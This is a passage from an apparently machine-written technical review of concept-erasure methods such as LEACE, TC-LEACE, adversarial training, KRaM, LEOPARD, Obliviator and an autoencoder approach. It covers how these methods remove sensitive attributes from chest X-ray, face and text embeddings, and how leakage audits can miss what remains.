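Embeddings from BiomedCLIP, a biomedical model, and DINOv2, a general-purpose one, gave similar results. TC-LEACE again avoided about three quarters of the linear loss, but conditional leakage was higher than after LEACE by 0.023 and 0.025. He and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a difference below 0.0785, the level of noise in the shuffled test. Both increases met that standard, but the standard is loose, and the increases were statistically detectable, though small.

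### Which patients bear the loss

About 73% of the linear classifier's loss under LEACE came from pairs of patients who differed in both diagnosis and tube status. Nearly all of these pairs consisted of a patient with a treated pneumothorax and one with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube. LEACE lowered the classifier's AUROC on such pairs from 0.95 to 0.61. For untreated pneumothorax, the AUROC against the same comparison group fell only from 0.89 to 0.81.

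LEACE shifts the scores as in the two-number example, lowering them for patients with tubes, who are mostly ill. Treated pneumothorax, which had been easier to detect than untreated, became harder to detect.

TC-LEACE partly keeps the tube as a shortcut, since treated cases remained slightly easier to detect than untreated ones. But the shortcut can't explain all of TC-LEACE's gain over LEACE, because it also beat LEACE by 0.046 on pairs in which neither patient had a tube.

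A hospital can estimate this loss before erasing anything. The formula based on normally distributed scores, applied to the original embeddings, predicted a loss of 0.146 from cross-group pairs. The actual loss was 0.128. The prediction was too high because group averages matched only approximately for new patients. A version that used the erased embeddings and corrected for the remaining mismatch came within 0.002 of the actual loss.

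The neural network lost only 0.021 under LEACE, because equal averages restrict only linear scores. As in the noise-free example, a nonlinear classifier may be able to detect which patients the edit moved and correct for it, though nothing guarantees this. A nonlinear attacker benefits in the same way. LEACE therefore mainly reduces the performance of linear classifiers, and it guarantees protection only against linear attackers.

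### Two audits that miss the leak

Before releasing the LEACE embeddings, the hospital might check them by training a linear probe for tube status on the embeddings used to fit the eraser and testing it on the same data. When He and colleagues did this, they got an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time. The theorem behind LEACE guarantees that result on the fitting data, so the check provides no evidence about new patients, nonlinear attackers or differences within a diagnosis.

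Another common check compares an attack on the embeddings with what the diagnosis alone reveals, but it can miss extra information in the embeddings. After LEACE, the attack reached 0.804, well below the ceiling of 0.886, yet an attacker who knows the diagnosis can still tell which patients with the same diagnosis have tubes, with an AUROC of 0.771.

The comparison fails because the overall AUROC is computed mostly from pairs that provide little information about conditional leakage. Each pair contains one patient with a tube and one without, and when the disease and the attribute are this strongly associated, the two patients have different diagnoses in about 80% of pairs. An attack could rank every same-diagnosis pair correctly and three quarters of the other pairs correctly, and its overall AUROC would still be only 0.80, so it would pass the audit despite detecting tubes perfectly within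 each diagnosis.

Eid and colleagues rely on this kind of comparison. In one test, the task was to detect smiles in photographs of faces, and the attribute to erase was sex. An attacker guessed sex correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 58.0% for guesses based only on whether the person smiled. Eid and colleagues conclude that the representation reveals no more about sex than the task prediction does. Their system erases within each label, so it may well leak little, but this comparison can't show that.

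An audit over all patients can also favour the wrong eraser. TC-LEACE would appear leakier than LEACE, at 0.857 against 0.804, although the two leaked almost equally within diagnoses. TC-LEACE scores higher because it deliberately keeps the association between diagnosis and tube status. After LEACE, a neural network trained only to detect pneumothorax produced scores that predicted tube status with an AUROC of 0.880, better than the attack designed to predict it. LEACE had left the permitted association in place but made it hard for linear models to use.

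He and colleagues recommend that hospitals test with nonlinear attackers that are given the diagnosis, and report results separately for each diagnosis, alongside the imputation ceiling. An average over both diagnoses could hide a serious leak in one.

### When subtraction increases leakage

A simpler method left more conditional leakage than no erasure did. In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023), Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues removed patients' recorded age, sex and race from chest X-ray embeddings with the same kind of regression and subtraction that Kim and colleagues used. In one of the models they tested, this lowered a linear probe's AUROC for sex from 0.979 to 0.507.

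He and colleagues applied the method to chest tubes and attacked the result with a neural network that knew the diagnosis.

| Model | Tube within diagnoses, original | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

For a yes-or-no attribute, the method subtracts the average difference between the two groups. Patients with tubes have pneumothorax much more often, so a large part of that difference is the appearance of pneumothorax. Subtracting it makes ill patients with tubes look much healthier than ill patients without them. An attacker who knows that a patient is ill can use this new difference to infer whether the patient has a tube.

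LEACE makes a similar shift, but calculates its size from the embedding, so it can't add information about the tube that the embedding lacked. The subtraction uses the recorded tube status instead, so a patient whose tube barely shows in the embedding still receives the full shift, which then reveals the tube. *LEACE* proves that this subtraction is the smallest possible edit that equalises group averages when each patient's attribute is known, yet it can reveal more about the tube than LEACE's larger edit.

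These results don't mean that Weber and colleagues' method leaks age, sex or race to the same degree. Those attributes usually have a much weaker association with a diagnosis than a chest tube has with pneumothorax, so the subtraction moves patients less along the direction of the disease. Weber and colleagues also tested their method only with linear readers that were not given the diagnosis, the setting where it works best.

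### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

A single medical example can't show how the effects depend on the strength of the association, so He and colleagues turned to CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as smiling or wearing earrings. They explored the data on a fifth of the people and did not look at the rest until they had fixed their hypotheses. They chose 100 pairs of labels in advance, with one label as the task and the other as the attribute, and 85 pairs had enough photographs to analyze. The attributes stand in for sensitive ones. The size of the difference π₁ − π₀ ranged from 0 to 0.68, but most pairs were weakly associated.

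The attribute remained easy to detect after LEACE. Across four general-purpose image models, attackers who knew the task label reached average AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90, so LEACE left more than 90% of the conditional leakage in place. Audits with and without the task label differed by only 0.003 on average, though the difference grew as the attribute and task became more strongly associated. For weakly associated pairs, it hardly matters which audit is used, as long as it includes a nonlinear attacker.

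Using only measurements from before the erasure, the formula explained 92–96% of the variation between pairs in cross-group loss. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC on cross-group pairs by 0.031 to 0.039.

He and colleagues predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce this loss on average over all 85 pairs. The average fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but the reduction was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing twelve hypotheses (p-values between 0.056 and 0.109). Almost all of the gain came from the third of pairs with the strongest association, where TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss. It made little difference in the middle third and was very slightly worse in the weakest third, probably because it deletes up to two directions where LEACE deletes one. They also predicted, correctly, that TC-LEACE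 would not increase conditional leakage.

This matters for race and sex, whose associations with a diagnosis are often weak. In the X-rays that Parikh and colleagues used, oedema was about 10 percentage points more common in men's images than in women's. With equal numbers of men and women, and an AUROC of 0.84 within each sex, the formula predicts that LEACE would lower a linear classifier's AUROC by only about 0.004, so TC-LEACE could improve little on it. TC-LEACE should help more when an attribute is strongly associated with the disease, as age is for some conditions.

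### Limits of the evidence

The medical evidence comes from one disease, one attribute and one hospital, and He and colleagues explored that data before settling on their analysis. Askari and Golnari erased sex, race and age with ordinary LEACE, and they probed for what remained across all patients together instead of among patients with the same diagnosis.

TC-LEACE also needs enough patients with each combination of diagnosis and tube. Only 170 of the 19,237 images show a tube without a pneumothorax, which left about 100 for estimating a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. Among patients without a pneumothorax, a linear attack on new patients did better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, with an AUROC of 0.651 against 0.608. The attacker's validation data contained between one and nine images of a tube without a pneumothorax, too few to choose the best attack within diagnoses. As a result,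 the main results understate the leakage for BiomedCLIP and DINOv2. After LEACE, the neural network alone reached 0.731 and 0.723, while the attacks selected by the planned procedure reached 0.648 and 0.671.

The hospital can partly reduce this problem by fitting the eraser on the same embeddings that it releases. In an additional analysis of RAD-DINO, this lowered the scores of linear attacks within each diagnosis to 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE, close to chance, but only to 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. The covariance formula predicts the linear leakage that remains after LEACE. A neural network still reached 0.655 after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE. The team did not report how well the diagnosis could still be predicted in this setting.

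Fitting on released data requires both the diagnosis and the attribute for those patients. The hospital can fit on other patients instead, but it still needs a sample with both labels, and it may not have recorded race or treatment history reliably. He and colleagues also consider only yes-or-no attributes and a single yes-or-no diagnosis. An embedding released for 14 conditions would permit more imputation, since several diagnoses together reveal more about a patient than one, and would need a broader definition of leakage.

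He and colleagues do not offer a nonlinear version of TC-LEACE. They advise hospitals concerned about nonlinear attackers to find a nonlinear eraser that works within each diagnosis, or to rely on access restrictions and data-use agreements.

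## Erasure against nonlinear readers

LEACE and TC-LEACE equalise only the groups' averages, so their guarantees do not cover a neural network, which can also use the spread and shape of each group's data. To stop every reader, an eraser must make the representation's distribution the same in every group. Nobody has found a formula that does this for realistic embeddings, and existing methods search for a solution by training.

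### What equal averages leave behind

Suppose one number in a representation is normally distributed with an average of 0 in both sexes, but its standard deviation is 1 for women and 3 for men. Its covariance with sex is zero, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, and a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. Ranking people by the number's distance from zero gives 0.80, because men's values tend to lie further out. A neural network needs just two hidden units to compute that distance:

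|x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0)

A nonlinear classifier can tell men from women using much smaller differences in spread if there are many of them. If men's standard deviation were a fifth larger than women's, a classifier using one such feature would have an AUROC of 0.56, while one using a hundred independent features would reach about 0.96.

### Erasing while the network trains

In adversarial training, the approach of Edwards and Storkey, the adversary learns to predict the attribute while the main network minimises

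task loss − λ × adversary's loss

where λ sets the importance of removal. If the adversary were always the best possible predictor, and its loss were the logistic loss, this would amount to minimising the task loss plus λ times the mutual information between the representation and the attribute. Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, and it is zero only when the two are independent.

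In practice, the adversary is a single network of limited size, trained a few steps at a time, and the main network only has to defeat that one. A linear adversary would already fail to detect the attribute from the number with unequal spreads, so training would not push the main network to change that number. A newly trained probe may therefore still detect the attribute, as one did with sex on Parikh and colleagues' X-rays.

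A second family replaces the adversary with a direct measure of the difference between groups. The usual choice is a kernel distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity score for two representations, such as

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared distance between the groups is then

MMD² = average k for two women + average k for two men − 2 × average k for a woman and a man

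With this kernel, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Training minimises the task loss plus λ × MMD².

The main weakness of MMD² is its sensitivity to the width σ. With a width of 1, the three averages in the example are 0.58, 0.23 and 0.30, so MMD² is 0.20. With a width of 100, nearly all pairs look alike and MMD² falls below one millionth, even though the groups are just as different. A network trained with that width would receive almost no signal to change. The estimate also needs large batches, and the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the batch size.

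Fair normalizing flows, the method behind Parikh and colleagues' main experiments, need neither an adversary nor a kernel. A normalizing flow is a network that can run backwards, so the density of its output z follows exactly from the density of its input x:

log p(z) = log p(x) + log |det ∂x/∂z|

The method trains one flow for each group and minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the difference between the groups' output densities. In the example, the women's flow could leave the number unchanged and the men's could divide it by 3. Both groups would then have the same distribution, so no reader could tell them apart. When the match is imperfect, the remaining difference between the densities limits how accurately any probe can identify the group, including untested ones.

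The reliability of that limit depends on how accurately the input densities are estimated, which is hard to get right in hundreds of dimensions. A hospital must also know each new patient's group to choose the right flow. Because flows are reversible, anyone who knows a patient's group and has the flow can recover the original representation.

### Erasing after training

Other methods work on embeddings from a finished model. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, introduced KRaM, which trains a small network to spread out people who share an attribute value, so that being close together no longer suggests belonging to the same group. It measures spread by the number of bits needed to store n representations of d numbers each to within an error ε:

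R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) ZZᵀ)

A second version, R(Z | K), ignores pairs of people with different attribute values. KRaM maximises

R(Z | K) − λ |R(Z) − b|

where b is the value of R before erasure. The penalty keeps the total volume roughly constant. Without it, the two groups could both expand and remain separable by a curved boundary, whereas shrinking the volume would push everyone together and destroy the other information. KRaM also works for continuous attributes such as age, but nothing guarantees that its best solution makes the representation independent of the attribute.

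Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, went back to the kernel distance. Their method, LEOPARD, keeps r directions of the embedding and deletes the rest, choosing the directions that make the groups' distributions most alike. It writes the projection as UUᵀ, where U has r columns, and minimises

γ ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD²

The first term keeps the columns nearly perpendicular and close to length 1, and a final step replaces the result with the nearest exact projection. LEOPARD sums five kernels so that it doesn't depend on a single width. Their widths range from an eighth of the typical distance between embeddings to twice that distance. A "cascaded" version applies a form of LEACE first, because matching by MMD alone tended to leave strong linear traces of the attribute.

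A projection can't rescale one group's values, so in that example LEOPARD couldn't divide the men's number by 3. It could only delete the number. When an embedding encodes an attribute nonlinearly, LEOPARD may therefore have to delete many directions, along with any other information they contain.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) allows the eraser to be a nonlinear map. Some earlier erasers expanded an embedding into nonlinear features and then erased linearly, but this stops only readers that are linear in those features. Obliviator instead minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the attribute. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent.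 For a yes-or-no attribute, it equals the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) between the two groups multiplied by a constant.

Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. A small neural network transforms the embeddings to lower their HSIC with the attribute, while keeping their HSIC with the original embeddings, the previous step's embeddings and, if available, the task labels high.
2. An eigenvalue calculation finds functions of the result that covary strongly with the things to keep and have zero covariance with the attribute. Their values become the input to the next round.

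The second step makes the remaining task information easier for the next network to preserve. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without these rounds, both gender and profession accuracy fell, then levelled off before the erasure was complete.

### The most that perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), by Basu Roy Chowdhury and several of the researchers behind KRaM, derives an upper limit on the information that survives. It assumes that the representation X takes finitely many values, that no value occurs in more than one group, and that the eraser has access to X but not to the attribute A. If the erased representation Z reveals nothing about A, then

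I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the old and new representations. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about a person's representation that remains once the person's group is known. The proof takes one line. By the chain rule,

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A) − I(Z; A | X)

The first term on the right is zero because erasure is perfect, the last is zero because the eraser uses only X, and the middle term is at most H(X | A).

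Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women. The women's representations take four equally common values, and the men's take four others, also equally common. A representation then contains 3 bits of information, one of which is the person's sex. An eraser can pair each of the women's values with one of the men's and output only the pair's number. This keeps 2 bits, which is the limit.

Such one-to-one pairing requires the groups' distributions to be the same apart from the names of the values. If the men's four values instead had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, a fixed mapping could match the groups only by merging two of the women's values and the men's two rarest ones. This would keep 1.5 bits, below the limit of 1.875. When the distributions differ in this way, the paper uses partly random mappings, which can lose less information, though they fell short of the limit in its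 tests on synthetic data.

The limit counts all information equally, so erasure can reach it and still lose information needed for the diagnosis. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, if every scan has a distinct representation, pairing each man with a woman reaches the limit, but at least 20 patients still get the wrong diagnosis.

### An autoencoder that receives the attribute

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a method designed to reach the same limit. An encoder turns the embedding x into 512 numbers, z. A decoder then reconstructs x from z and the attribute c. Training minimises

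‖x − decoder(z, c)‖² + λ × HSIC(z, c)

The decoder receives the attribute separately, so z needs to contain only the other information required for reconstruction. This reconstruction requirement replaces the part of Obliviator that keeps HSIC with the original embeddings high. Simai and colleagues prove that HSIC is an unreliable measure of retained information, because multiplying z by a tiny number preserves its information but drives its HSIC with the original embeddings towards zero. Obliviator normalises its outputs, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

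They also prove that if reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the attribute, z keeps as much information as any erased representation can. The theorem assumes the embedding is built from two independent factors, the attribute and everything worth keeping. This rules out entanglement, as when the embedding encodes a disease that is more common in men.

Simai and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. They used artificial data with three numbers to preserve, only the first of which was related to the attribute. As they strengthened that relationship, probes for the attribute stayed at chance and the other two numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. The first number became steadily harder to recover, which is unavoidable if the attribute is to stay hidden.

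### Accuracy on the shared benchmarks

Researchers have mostly compared these methods on text. In Bias in Bios, the task is to predict one of 28 professions and the attribute is gender. In two collections of tweets, the task is to predict whether a tweet is happy or sad, or whether it mentions another user. The attribute in the tweets is called race, but the label comes from the tweet's dialect (African-American or Standard American English), not from what the writer reported.

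The table compares each accuracy with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. The KRaM figures come from Saillenfest and Lemberger's reimplementation, and the Obliviator figures come from Simai and colleagues' comparison. DeepMoji is a network for analysing emotion in tweets.

| Task and embeddings | Method | Attribute accuracy (baseline) | Task accuracy (baseline) |
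|---|---|---|---|
| Profession, BERT | KRaM | 56.4% (53.5%) | 51.4% (33.5%) |
| Profession, BERT | LEOPARD, 150 directions kept | 55.9% (53.5%) | 65.5% (33.5%) |
| Profession, BERT | LEOPARD, 50 directions kept | 54.1% (53.5%) | 54.1% (33.5%) |
| Profession, BERT | Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% (53.7%) | about 56% (30%) |
| Profession, BERT | Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% (53.7%) | about 61% (30%) |
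| Profession, BERT | Autoencoder | about 56% (53.7%) | about 74% (30%) |
| Sentiment, DeepMoji | KRaM | 53.7% (50%) | 73.9% (50%) |
| Sentiment, DeepMoji | LEOPARD, 15 directions kept | 57.2% (50%) | 70.2% (50%) |
| Sentiment, BERT | Autoencoder | 64.1% (63.1%) | 67.2% (54.6%) |
| Mentions, BERT | Autoencoder | 52.9% (50.1%) | 69.1% (50%) |

Before erasure, probes identified gender from the BERT embeddings with 99.4% accuracy and profession with about 80%. On the DeepMoji embeddings, they identified race with 88% accuracy and sentiment with 76%. The autoencoder lowered profession accuracy by about 6 points, while Obliviator without task labels lowered it by about 24. At a stronger setting, the autoencoder reduced gender accuracy to 54.7%, and profession accuracy was still 72.3%. On the mentions task, the autoencoder did about as well as Obliviator with task labels.

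The studies evaluated their results differently, so small differences between rows mean little. Akbari and colleagues tested each representation with ten probes and kept the highest accuracy. For the best of five earlier methods, which included KRaM, that accuracy was still 8 to 14 points above the baseline. Simai and colleagues ran each method five times and reported the run with the best trade-off.

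The benchmarks also differ in how strongly the attribute is associated with the task. The tweets Saillenfest and Lemberger used are balanced for both race and sentiment, which helps explain why KRaM lost only 2 points there but 29 on professions. In Bias in Bios, an ordinary classifier predicts professions in different proportions for men and women. The absolute differences in predicted shares sum to 0.57 over the 28 professions, so about 29% of the men would need a different predicted profession to match the women. With equally many men and women, the best guess of gender from the predicted profession alone would be right about 64% of the time.

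The association between gender and profession can't explain most of the lost accuracy. Zhao and Gordon's argument extends to more than two classes. If men's and women's true professions differ as much as their predicted ones, the error rates of a classifier satisfying demographic parity must add up to at least 29 percentage points across the two groups. A classifier that is wrong about 20% of people already exceeds this minimum, with a sum of roughly 40. Much of the loss must therefore come from the way the embedding mixes gender with profession or from the erasers themselves. The autoencoder lost less accuracy on the same embeddings, which suggests that the erasers are at least partly responsible.

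The predicted professions also provide a check on the erasure. If a representation were independent of gender, the 0.57 would fall to zero. With LEOPARD at 50 directions it fell only to 0.29, although probes predicted gender barely better than the baseline. With Obliviator it fell to about 0.41, which is hard to reconcile with complete erasure unless the measurement comes from an earlier round. Accuracy can miss such leakage because weak evidence that someone is female doesn't change the guess of a probe that defaults to "male". Simai and colleagues tested their own representations for independence directly. On the mentions data, the test detected dependence in none of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, but in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000.

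### How the price rises

Akbari and colleagues measured both accuracies after every round of Obliviator, which shows how the loss of task accuracy builds up. The first rounds are quick and lose little. On the BERT biographies, without profession labels, lowering gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds. Going from 65% to 60% took 108 seconds, and the last 6 points took 324 seconds. Early rounds can remove traces of gender that have little to do with profession. The remaining traces are more closely related to profession, and profession labels help most in removing them.

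A second experiment, on DeepMoji embeddings of tweets, varied how strongly dialect was associated with sentiment. The team raised the share of happy tweets that were in African-American English from 50% to 80% and made the opposite change among sad tweets. Obliviator received no sentiment labels. The table gives the accuracy of sentiment predictions at successive stages of erasure.

| Accuracy of the best race probe | 50% share | 60% share | 70% share | 80% share |
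|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Without an association, almost complete erasure lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point. At a share of 80%, it lowered it by nearly 15 points, all but 2 of them lost after race accuracy had dropped to 75%. Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the dependence between race and the embedding. That is right if the skew is an accident of sampling. If the population has the same skew, the estimate is correct and the loss is what marginal invariance always causes, since at a share of 80% the sentiment label alone identifies the dialect four times out of five.

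The loss of accuracy also depends on the model that produced the embeddings. If separate features encode gender and profession, an eraser can remove gender and leave profession intact. Akbari and colleagues expected more capable language models to separate the two better, and compared BERT with GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B on Bias in Bios. GPT-2, which is about as capable as BERT, gave similar results. Llama and DeepSeek kept more profession accuracy at each level of erasure, and when the eraser had profession labels, DeepSeek lost only a little accuracy by the end of erasure. The team concludes that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and is not necessarily fixed by how gender and work are related.

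The evidence for better separation is indirect, because the team inferred it from the smaller loss of task accuracy during erasure and did not measure it separately. Simai and colleagues' results are also less clear-cut. In their comparison, Obliviator's profession accuracy on DeepSeek fell from 85% before erasure to about 70% at best, with gender accuracy at 57%. Their autoencoder's profession accuracy after erasure was higher on DeepSeek (76%) than on BERT (74%), but it had also started higher on DeepSeek and fell slightly more.

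## What can still be recovered after removal

Researchers usually consider an attribute removed when a probe can no longer predict it. That result covers only one probe, tested on one set of people at one point in the model. Anyone who obtains the representation can train a new or more powerful probe, or use data from different people, and may recover the attribute. Layers after the edit may also rebuild it from correlated features.

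### Training a new probe

In adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy can fall to chance while the attribute is still readable. Suppose a network stores sex as +1 for women and −1 for men. Once the adversary has learned this rule, the network can swap the signs, which makes the adversary wrong until it relearns, and then swap them again. The adversary's accuracy averages about 50%, yet a probe trained on the finished network would identify everyone's sex.

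Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found a less extreme gap in networks that classified tweets, reported in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They took the race labels from the dialect of the tweets and balanced the data so that the task labels carried no information about the attribute. After training each network against an adversary, they trained a new attacker with the same architecture as the adversary. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

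| Task | Attribute | New attacker's accuracy, standard training | New attacker's accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the sentiment network, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, which suggested complete removal. The new attacker reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Larger adversaries, a heavier penalty and several adversaries at once each helped in some settings, but none removed the attribute completely. With five adversaries, the attacker still reached 54.8%. Rare words may explain part of the leak. The tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than those on which attackers were evenly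 split, perhaps because the network had seen those words too seldom to learn to hide them.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, ran a much larger test, with eight removal methods and six datasets. Their attack used an automated search over model types, model settings and ways of preparing the data, and fitted about 110,000 models. At strong removal settings, attackers did little better than guessing against methods that add randomness or round the representation to a few bits. Against the other methods, including an adversarial one and the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues, attackers did much better than guessing at many or all removal settings.

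Cerrato and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. If a network has no randomness and never gives two different inputs the same representation, then

I(Z; S) = I(X; S)

where X is the input, Z the representation and S the attribute. In such a network each representation corresponds to exactly one input, so it contains all the information about the attribute that the input did. Rounding escapes the theorem because it merges inputs, and so can a common type of unit, the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. When the team tried the adversarial method with ReLUs, however, it still did not remove the attribute consistently.

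The theorem concerns what is recoverable in principle. A network can pack the two groups so closely together that no practical probe can separate them, without changing the mutual information. The attacks are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem is that these methods leak in practice.

### Deleting the wrong direction

A removal method has to locate the attribute, and it can miss some of it. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods for removing gender from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. One method computes a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and deletes it from every word that isn't inherently gendered. The other trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in the last number, which users then drop.

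Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words with the strongest female associations before removal and the 500 with the strongest male associations, and clustered them into two groups without using labels. The groups matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words after the first method and 85.6% after the second, compared with almost 100% before removal. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy after the first method and 96.5% after the second. The word "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because deleting one direction barely changes the distances between such words.

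A linear classifier could have separated the words into the same two clusters, because the algorithm assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, which makes the boundary between the clusters flat. The methods had therefore left a strong linear signal of gender outside the direction they deleted.

Another risk is that a probe trained to find the direction may also use features of the task. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the attribute's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof assumes the probe is trained for the widest margin, meaning the largest distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. Using the task features widens the margin if they help to separate those examples.

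Suppose each person has a profession number p, which is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and a gender number g, which is 1 for men and −1 for women. A gender probe needs only g, but it might give p a weight of 0.6 and g a weight of 0.8. Deleting that direction, as INLP does, changes the profession number to

0.64p − 0.48g

A male surgeon's profession number drops from 1 to 0.16, while a female surgeon's rises to 1.12. A classifier that uses only this number treated them alike before the removal but now treats them differently. LEACE uses no probe and so avoids probe errors, but it caused the same kind of shift in the earlier two-number example because the attribute and the disease were associated.

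Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that had no reason to use the attribute, because every training example had the same value of it. Removal should have left these classifiers unchanged, but whenever the attribute was associated with the task, repeated rounds of INLP reduced a classifier of sentence pairs to chance accuracy and two classifiers of tweets to below 60% accuracy. In an artificial task where the attribute was sentence length, stopping INLP when accuracy began to fall would have been too late, because the classifier already depended on length. Changing the length at that point moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Adversarial training also made a classifier that had not used the attribute start using it.

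Because INLP lowered the accuracy of classifiers that had never used the attribute, amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that they relied on it.

### Readers outside the guarantee

Even when linear erasure works perfectly, the output of an ordinary classifier can reveal the attribute. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, give an example with four clusters of points at the corners of a square. Suppose women occupy the top-right and bottom-left corners and men the other two. Both groups average to the centre, so the best linear probe outputs a constant. But a classifier with four classes can learn one class per corner, and its predicted class reveals each person's sex. The boundary between any two classes is a straight line, but picking the highest of four scores is a nonlinear step.

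Ravfogel and colleagues used RLACE to erase gender from BERT embeddings of the Bias in Bios biographies. They then trained one linear classifier to give each biography an invented label and a second to predict gender from that label alone. With four to eight labels, the two classifiers together recovered gender almost completely.

A classifier with only two classes is less likely to reveal the removed attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that if a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and no linear classifier can guess gender correctly more than 51% of the time, then any linear two-class classifier flags men and women at rates that differ by at most 2 percentage points. Giving the groups equal averages isn't enough to meet that condition. In the two-number example, a threshold applied after LEACE still guessed the attribute correctly for 75% of patients. In practice, classifiers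 trained to tell two professions apart revealed much less about gender than two-class classifiers designed to leak it.

Nonlinear erasers also need testing against several kinds of probe. On the mentions data, Simai and colleagues' neural network identified dialect correctly 52.9% of the time, barely better than guessing, but a much simpler method that copies the label of the most similar tweets reached 57.3%. On the biographies, the probes differed less, and none was more than 3.1 points above the baseline.

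Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* that nobody can prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering the attribute without damaging the representation, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, which no practical probe could detect but anyone with the key could read.

### New people and new places

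He and colleagues also show how far apart LEACE leaves the groups' averages for patients who were not in the fitting sample. If the original signal was strong, the squared distance between these averages after whitening is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of patients in the fitting sample.

With equally large groups, the squared distance is roughly 4d/n, where n is the number of people LEACE is fitted on and d is how many numbers represent each person. If a hospital fits LEACE on 10,000 patients with 768 numbers each, the squared distance is about 0.31. For normally distributed data, an attacker with plenty of training examples could then reach an AUROC of about 0.65 with a linear probe. Fitting LEACE on 100,000 patients would reduce the AUROC to about 0.55.

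That calculation assumes that the new patients come from the same population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that nobody can guarantee that a representation is fair without access to the data distribution it will be used on. An eraser fitted at one hospital equalises the averages for that hospital's mix of diseases, machines and patients. If women at another hospital more often have portable X-rays, the averages can separate again.

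### Later layers and retrained classifiers

An attribute erased at one layer of a running model may be readable again a few steps later. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a linear probe on an early layer explained 90% of the variation in one property of galaxies, and none after erasure with LEACE. One attention step later, where the model combines information from different parts of its input, a new probe could read the property nearly as well as without erasure. The study measured only whether the property could be decoded, so the model may have rebuilt the original signal or formed a different one. Both are possible because LEACE leaves nonlinear traces that the next layer can make linear again.

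To erase an attribute from a whole model, *LEACE* recommends working through the layers in order. The researcher fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, passes the edited numbers to the second layer, fits another eraser there, and so on. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model and applying them together may fail, because each edit changes the numbers that later layers receive.

Further training can also bring an attribute back. If an eraser stays fixed while the network before it keeps learning, the network can move the information into directions that the eraser doesn't delete. Eid and colleagues therefore refit their erasers every five passes through the training data. Retraining only the prediction layer can also undo part of the benefit, as it did with the LEACE-erased biographies.

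A model can also keep relying on an attribute that a linear probe no longer detects. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, lists three possible reasons. The model may encode the attribute's effects nonlinearly, spread them over other units, or have already built them into later computation.

### Linear erasure on chest X-rays

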